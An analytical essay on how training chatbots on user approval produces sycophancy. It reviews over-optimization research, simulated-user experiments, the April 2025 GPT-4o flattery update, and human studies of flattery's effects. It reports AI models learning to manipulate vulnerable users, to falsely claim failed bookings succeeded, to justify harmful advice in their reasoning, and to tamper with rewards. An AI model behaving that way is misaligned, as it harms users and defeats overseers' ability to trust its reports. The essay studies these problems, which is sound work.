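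When an app sends the highest-scoring of several drafts, as Chai did with four, the size of the approval gap no longer matters if the score always ranks flattery above candour. An advantage of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.06, because the app sends a flattering reply whenever at least one draft is flattering. If each draft has a 10% chance of being flattering, that happens 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time with four drafts and 81% of the time with sixteen.

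### Goals with missing parts

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a model to show when optimizing part of what someone wants leaves them worse off overall. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the AI system's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system keeps raising its objective for as long as it can.

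If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources for something in its objective, and score higher. This need not be terrible if the lowest value is tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any outcome, however bad, there is a threshold such that if the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute is below it, full optimization is sure to end at least that badly. Choosing a cleverer proxy or a different algorithm doesn't help as long as the proxy leaves something out.

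Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue A, quality of engagement B, diversity of content C and community well-being D, and total value is A + B + C + D. The system's objective, however, includes only A and B. Because attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that A and B are 1 and C and D are 7, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The system continues past this point because its objective can still rise, and it stops when A and B are about 7.1 and C and D are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

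The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses are possible only if an attribute can fall much further, as a user's health or savings arguably can.

Two other assumptions, that the objective never changes and that optimization runs to the end, fit chatbots less well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, or if the person revises the objective at short intervals. The second guarantee requires that the system not waste resources and that each new objective cover whatever the person currently cares about most. Companies do change their rewards between versions of a chatbot, so they are closer to this interactive case than to the theorem's fixed objective. But the person in their model can see the whole state of the world before choosing the next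 objective, while a company that sees ratings and return visits can't tell whether last month's advice ended a user's marriage.

### The over-optimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when language models at OpenAI are optimized against a learned reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score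 rose, peaked and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed

- R = d(a − b·d) for choosing the best of n responses
- R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula the score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The team fitted it to selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

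Mean value doesn't rise at first in the business-plan example because the starting model already gave the best available reply 90% of the time. Adding a useless reply with approval 0.50 and value 0 produces an initial rise. Suppose this reply makes up 40% of the starting model's output and the other two stay in a nine-to-one ratio. Mean value then rises from 0.51 before training to 0.61 at β = 0.1, because training removes useless replies. It falls to −0.04 at β = 0.02, because flattering replies replace candid ones.

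Gao and colleagues showed that if the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly. Since the gold score fell, some of the errors must have been worse than such noise. For example, the reward model may have given high scores to responses unlike any in its training data.

Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at about the same distance from its starting point. The KL penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

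Some training methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

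Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K passes about log M, further optimization can't produce real improvement and may undo some of the earlier gains. More data helps slowly. In their experiments, M grew 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as the judge. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

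These experiments study a narrower problem than flattery. They treat the judge's own preferences as the true goal, and the problem arises because the reward model copies those preferences imperfectly. In the business-plan example, the approval scores match users' preferences exactly, and users prefer the flattering reply. Collecting more comparisons would help a reward model copy what users like, including flattery, but it wouldn't close the gap between what they like and what is good for them.

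### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what training on ratings does when some users reward bad behaviour. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers sorted the conversations into good and bad by these ratings, retrained the model on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They did this in four settings where the behaviour that earned good ratings conflicted with the user's interests.

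| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks |
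| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The starting model hardly ever behaved in these ways, except in some cases in the advice setting. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The result also held for Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In their most important experiment, the team no longer assumed that every user rewards bad advice. They made only 2% of users in the therapy setting vulnerable, with descriptions implying that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% came across as independent and gave sensible ratings. The trained model encouraged harmful wishes in the vulnerable group and behaved properly with everyone else. It did so even when no user was called gullible, so it could distinguish the two groups by other cues.

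The reweighting rule explains why a small minority is enough. Training adjusts the replies to each kind of prompt separately, so the majority's ratings offer little protection to users whom the model can distinguish from the majority. If 98% of users in the original business-plan example prefer candour by 0.06 and 2% prefer flattery by 0.06, then at β = 0.02 flattery falls from 10% to about 0.6% for the majority and rises from 10% to 69% for the minority. The average across all users drops from 10% to about 2%, which would look like a large improvement despite the increase for the minority.

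Standard tests also missed the problem. On published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, models trained in the therapy setting with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the starting model. Even models trained with only exploitable users often showed no clear change.

The team then tried two remedies. The first, mixing in ordinary safety-training examples, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The second used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. It asked one user who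 wanted to fly to New York whether the weather made it a good idea. The judge was least reliable at catching this kind of subtle steering. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the more blatant conduct, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text does not reliably reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is poor evidence of intent. But the result suggests that a developer who checks the reasoning for signs of malice could miss the problem.

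### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for approval with product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different biographies read two versions of each message, commented on them and picked one. In the simpler training method, the model imitated the winning messages. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misconduct. El and Zou report that misconduct appeared despite instructions to stay truthful.

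The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that readers liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
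| Social media | Win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased with both training methods. In one typical case, a trained model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description.

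Many people know the study by the larger percentages in its abstract, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is correct for Qwen, but the increase was from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. The 40% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches amounts to about four pitches, and Qwen had barely become more persuasive. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but the evidence for a large drop in honesty comes mostly from one model in one task.

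### Whether rewarded flattery spreads to worse conduct

A chatbot that learns only to flatter is a limited problem, but the problem would be far more serious if training on flattery also taught the model to deceive or cheat in situations where nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that starts with sycophancy can progress to the more extreme behavior of reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that calculates its reward. According to Williams and colleagues, this happened only in very rare cases, after a carefully designed sequence of training tasks. The study is evidence that the progression is possible, but it gives little reason to expect it from ordinary approval training.

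In Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. This is a stronger warning about reward hacking in general than about flattery. Cheating on a coding task plainly breaks the rules, but a flattering reply can pass for kindness, so a model may not treat the two as the same sort of act.

Direct evidence on whether behaviour learned through approval training spreads is mixed. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour learned in one version of a setting reliably spread to the others, for example from drug use to theft, and often carried over to different settings. Yet scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so the spread seems to have been widest among situations that resembled the training. Safety violations rose among Meta's heart-trained models, a side effect outside the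 rewarded behaviour, but the rise was small and did not grow with the weight on hearts. Clubic reported that flattery and sycophantic agreement have separate internal representations, which also counts against the idea that one automatically leads to the other.

### How far the simulations carry over

One can object that the researchers in these experiments built users who reward terrible advice and then trained models on little else. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, because its simulated users have a good time after taking up smoking or theft. They also trained until ratings stopped rising and then examined the version with the highest rating. Commercial developers normally mix approval with rewards for accuracy and safety, and their models are now far more capable than the ones in these studies.

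Results under gentler conditions support the objection about the size of the effect. El and Zou trained for a single pass on only 1,024 items per task, and most of their increases were a few points or less. Meta gave hearts a limited weight alongside other rewards, and its chatbot learned to sign off with "Sending Love" rather than to encourage drug use. Mild pressure also produces far less flattery than strong pressure in the business-plan example.

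The objection is weaker when applied to the use of simulated users. El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained model. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. This test covered persuasion in one task and did not measure harm. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code.

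The experiment with 2% vulnerable users also relies on much weaker assumptions about real users than the others do. It requires only that some people reward bad advice, even if the average person doesn't, and that the model can recognize them. Chatbots with memory have plenty of information they could use to do so. Meta's published averages could not reveal such targeting if it occurred, but they are not evidence that it did.

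It is unclear whether better training methods would make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful optimization to produce more effective manipulation. But when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns instead of one or two, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method, a plausible but untested explanation.

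A developer can keep optimization pressure low, and the curve found by Gao and colleagues suggests that stopping early would capture much of the benefit. But it is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold reward to check against. Meta noticed that it had over-optimized its character chatbot because engagement, which it wanted to increase, stopped improving. If approval keeps rising while users get worse advice, the ratings and usage figures may not show a peak.

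## How a flattering GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o did well on ratings and usage figures, although some of the company's own testers thought it was off. OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was much more detailed and covered the training changes, the tests and the launch decision. Willison (2025), who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service outage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later gave an outside account in the New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. The most specific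 claims about the test results come from employees whom the article does not name.

### Several changes in one update

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by making many small adjustments to its training, testing them separately and then combining them into a single model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update, engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Staff came to call the eventual winner HH.

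The adjustments included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One of them was the new reward built from thumbs ratings. OpenAI says that each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It says the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but did not say what that signal measured or how much influence it lost.

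An invented example shows how separate tests can miss such a problem. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.04. Before training, the model flatters 10% of the time. Training then follows the exponential rule from the previous section, with β = 0.01.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Flattering replies after training |
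|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Under 0.001% |
| Any one | 0.06 | 0.03% |
| Any two | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| All three | −0.02 | 45% |

An engineer who tried each change separately would find almost no flattery in any of the three models.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and other explanations from inside the company differ in emphasis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examining HH blamed one ingredient, the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, gives the model standing instructions before a conversation begins. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither OpenAI post gives results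 from removing one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

It is also unclear how new the thumbs data were. In its first post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches models, but in the second it called the thumbs reward an addition. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose training examples. Users' preferences already influenced the model in another way. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

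### What each test could detect

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec said models should avoid it. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of the launch process.

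The Model Spec came close to describing the missing test. According to the passage that Georgetown Law quotes, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester could ask each question neutrally, ask it again with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the facts change. Researchers had already published datasets for such tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

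Such a test might still have missed some of HH's worst behaviour. OpenAI found that the model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law describes an exchange in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A test for altered facts would not flag that reply.

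Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them tested for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. The user who had stopped taking medication was not malicious. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, though it has not said how HH did on them. Its tests for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, mostly tracked progress and did not directly block releases. Georgetown Law connects the episode to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time in the previous year. Those cuts may have contributed, but more time testing for malicious use would not obviously have revealed the model's flattery.

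The A/B tests came closest to real use. OpenAI says only that the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among the candidates because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. No one has published how large either advantage was.

If flattery earned users' approval, it would have registered as an improvement in both the training and these tests. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as they did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

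Daily return was a separate measure, and by then an important one at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had started using an outside firm to track usage in early 2023, a decision he called "controversial at the time". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". HH fits that view poorly, since people apparently returned to it more often and OpenAI soon judged it a mistake. There is no evidence that the company trained HH to produce return visits. But if the employees' account is right, return visits gave a version an advantage when OpenAI chose which one to release. If so, this is the most direct evidence that engagement, along with approval, helped HH reach the public.

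### The warning from the testers

One check did pick up the problem. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the model to catch faults that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this is the job of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told them that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language.

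OpenAI and the unnamed employees give different accounts of how specific this warning was. OpenAI says some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a Slack discussion might not have counted as a formal flag. But if the employees are right, decision-makers could have learned what was wrong with HH before they released it. It is not known whether they read the channel.

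OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between positive test results and the testers' subjective impressions. OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither the company nor the New York Times has named the person who approved the release. Turley oversaw the update, but he may not have made the decision alone.

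Overruling testers is sometimes reasonable, because a few people's impressions are a noisy measure and a company that waited for every expert to like every version would release very little. How reasonable it was here depends partly on how often such objections had proved right before, which OpenAI has not disclosed. But OpenAI relied on the testers to judge qualities that its metrics could miss, so good scores on those metrics gave it little reason to think the testers were wrong.

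### Four days of HH

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it published little beforehand and put few details in the release notes. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The Decoder reports that people on X and Reddit baited the model with absurd questions and shared the answers. In effect, they ran the missing sycophancy test in public, with prompts that made flattery easy to recognize. It would have been harder to recognize for someone in the A/B test who received a little extra praise for a sensible idea.

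The A/B results may have been right despite the outcry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but the typical user may have continued to like it. OpenAI has not released the ratings that HH received after the full launch. If most users did prefer HH, the A/B test measured their preference correctly, and a larger test would only have confirmed the result. That would weaken the view that the episode was a lapse in quality control.

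OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, since this was much faster than replacing the model. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

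OpenAI told users that the replacement had "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the replacement as GG, an update from late March, and report that GG was among the versions Altman meant when he called the "last couple of" updates too sycophantic. OpenAI could have rolled back to an earlier version to remove GG's flattery, but because each update bundles many changes, it would also have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which it wanted to keep.

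If GG was already too sycophantic, the April changes in HH explain only part of the problem, because they made an existing tendency worse. Earlier training on users' choices between answers could be one source of that tendency, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. The rollback removed HH but left a milder form of sycophancy in the default model.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's promises addressed most of the gaps in its tests. It said it would:

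- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a release even when A/B results looked good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including checks against the Model Spec
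- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate reaction, since the user has had time to see how the advice turned out. But it still measures approval, and a user who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may report being very satisfied.

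The later record documents changes to the product more clearly than changes to the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI sped up work it had already begun on sycophancy tests. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model, which they describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also let users choose among personalities, as it had promised.

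Even with these improvements, it is unclear whether a tester's objection can now stop a launch when the metrics look good. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI was still trying to increase usage that October, when an internal "Code Orange" memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it on February 13, 2026. OpenAI officially cited declining traffic, but The Decoder relayed a report that its officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

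Court filings have so far added accusations but few details about the April decision. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who says that GPT-4o's medical advice injured him, quotes OpenAI's first post as an admission that the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". The Florida Attorney General goes further in a June 2026 complaint, calling sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to draw people into deeper conversations. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but it does not establish what OpenAI intended, and people may ask many questions whose right answer is yes.

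*Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* (Arab News) reports that at least eight states have since alleged that OpenAI misled people about whether its safety testing was adequate. Internal records would be better evidence than any of these complaints. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general demanded documents in June 2026 on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. Those documents could show how far ahead HH was in the A/B tests, what the testers wrote about it, and who decided to release it.

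## Whether what users approve of harms them

Even if most users preferred HH, it might still be worse for them, so researchers have to measure both how much people like a response and how it affects them. Recent experiments that did so give fairly strong evidence that flattering advice changes people's judgement, at least immediately afterwards. The evidence that it makes people dependent is weaker. The evidence on psychosis and suicide is mostly individual cases and counts without a comparison group.

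### One conversation about a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or might do. Another language model graded whether each response endorsed the action.

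Some prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their disputes. The team chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

The study's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be the average gap in percentage points across the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). It can't be an ordinary percentage increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. For general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates count only responses that clearly took a side, which a typical model did in 885 of 3,027 general advice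 cases.

The team then tested the effect on people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item, on seven-point scales, after the flattering version.

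| Rating | Imagined dispute, experiment 1 | Imagined dispute, experiment 2 | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

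The ratings of response quality and willingness to return matter most for training, because they resemble thumbs-up ratings and user retention. Training on either would have favoured the flattering response, which left people surer of themselves and less ready to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

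Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests they did not discount its praise. Telling people a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like made no detectable difference to their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Criticism may therefore have made people more apologetic while flattery had little effect. A later experiment with 1,099 people supports this possibility. It compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and found that, after one conversation, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

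This gap weakens the claim that flattery changes people more than it weakens the claim about approval, because a company choosing between these two responses by ratings or return visits would still have chosen the flattering one. Whether that response served people worse depends on whether they were at fault. The forum had judged that they were in the imagined disputes, but nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel more certain. The conversations about real conflicts also had the smallest effects, and the researchers recorded whether people intended to apologize or return rather than what they later did.

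### Warm models and false answers

People can also like a chatbot because it sounds kind, and Meta's predictor of hearts scored warm language highly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how warmth affects a model's accuracy.

Researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. The warm versions made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

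| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average effect on plain questions was below that range.

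Warmth itself probably caused the errors. In a control experiment, the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. A company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

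The study tested models, so it does not show that users believed the false answers or suffered from them. It also made models warmer by training them to imitate warm text, a simple method that lacks the separate reward for accuracy usually included in commercial training. Instructing models to be warm without retraining them had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they did not test whether this preserves accuracy.

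### Three weeks of flattering advice

Most experiments on flattery end after one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on personal topics, mostly about doing something unwise such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend. The neutral version gave balanced responses, and a second model removed any praise from them.

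Participants with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the flattery group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The flattery group also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

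People in the flattery group seem to have compared the chatbot with the people around them. They felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by those people, and the smaller the gap, the less satisfied they were with their social lives. The gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect. In a separate experiment by the same team, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

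Many of the other results were null. Of the four main outcomes the team had named in advance, flattery changed only the preference for the chatbot over people. It did not detectably affect how well participants felt other people understood them, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or their tendency to rate themselves above average. The groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Flattery was also no better or worse for participants' emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging style. The finding on social satisfaction particularly needs replication because the team had planned that measure as exploratory.

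Ibrahim and colleagues also tested directly which style people prefer. They had 500 participants talk briefly to all three versions, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

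Participants therefore tended to prefer the style that lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial, although different people took part in each study. The harm was small and the preference was clear, so a company could raise its ratings a lot without noticing the harm. But the preference for flattery is far from universal, since almost half of participants chose another style after only three exchanges with each.

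Preferring a chatbot for advice is also much weaker than depending on one. The trial lasted only three weeks and showed a shift in preference under instructions to keep talking. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the trial did not test the personal profiles that made models more agreeable in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Two linked studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured dependence more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the month. They also reported more compulsive use and more distress at being without the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores on these measures.

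The trial was randomized, but this result was not. Researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation topic, while participants decided how long to talk beyond a requested five minutes a day. The correlation therefore has several possible explanations:

- Time with the chatbot replaced time with people and made users lonelier.
- People who were becoming lonelier turned to the chatbot more.
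- Something else, such as losing a job or a partner, caused both.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for differences that existed on the first day, but not for later events such as a breakup in the second week. A stronger test would randomly assign some people a limit on how long they could use the chatbot and compare them with people who had no limit.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socializing. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28. The results are therefore little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

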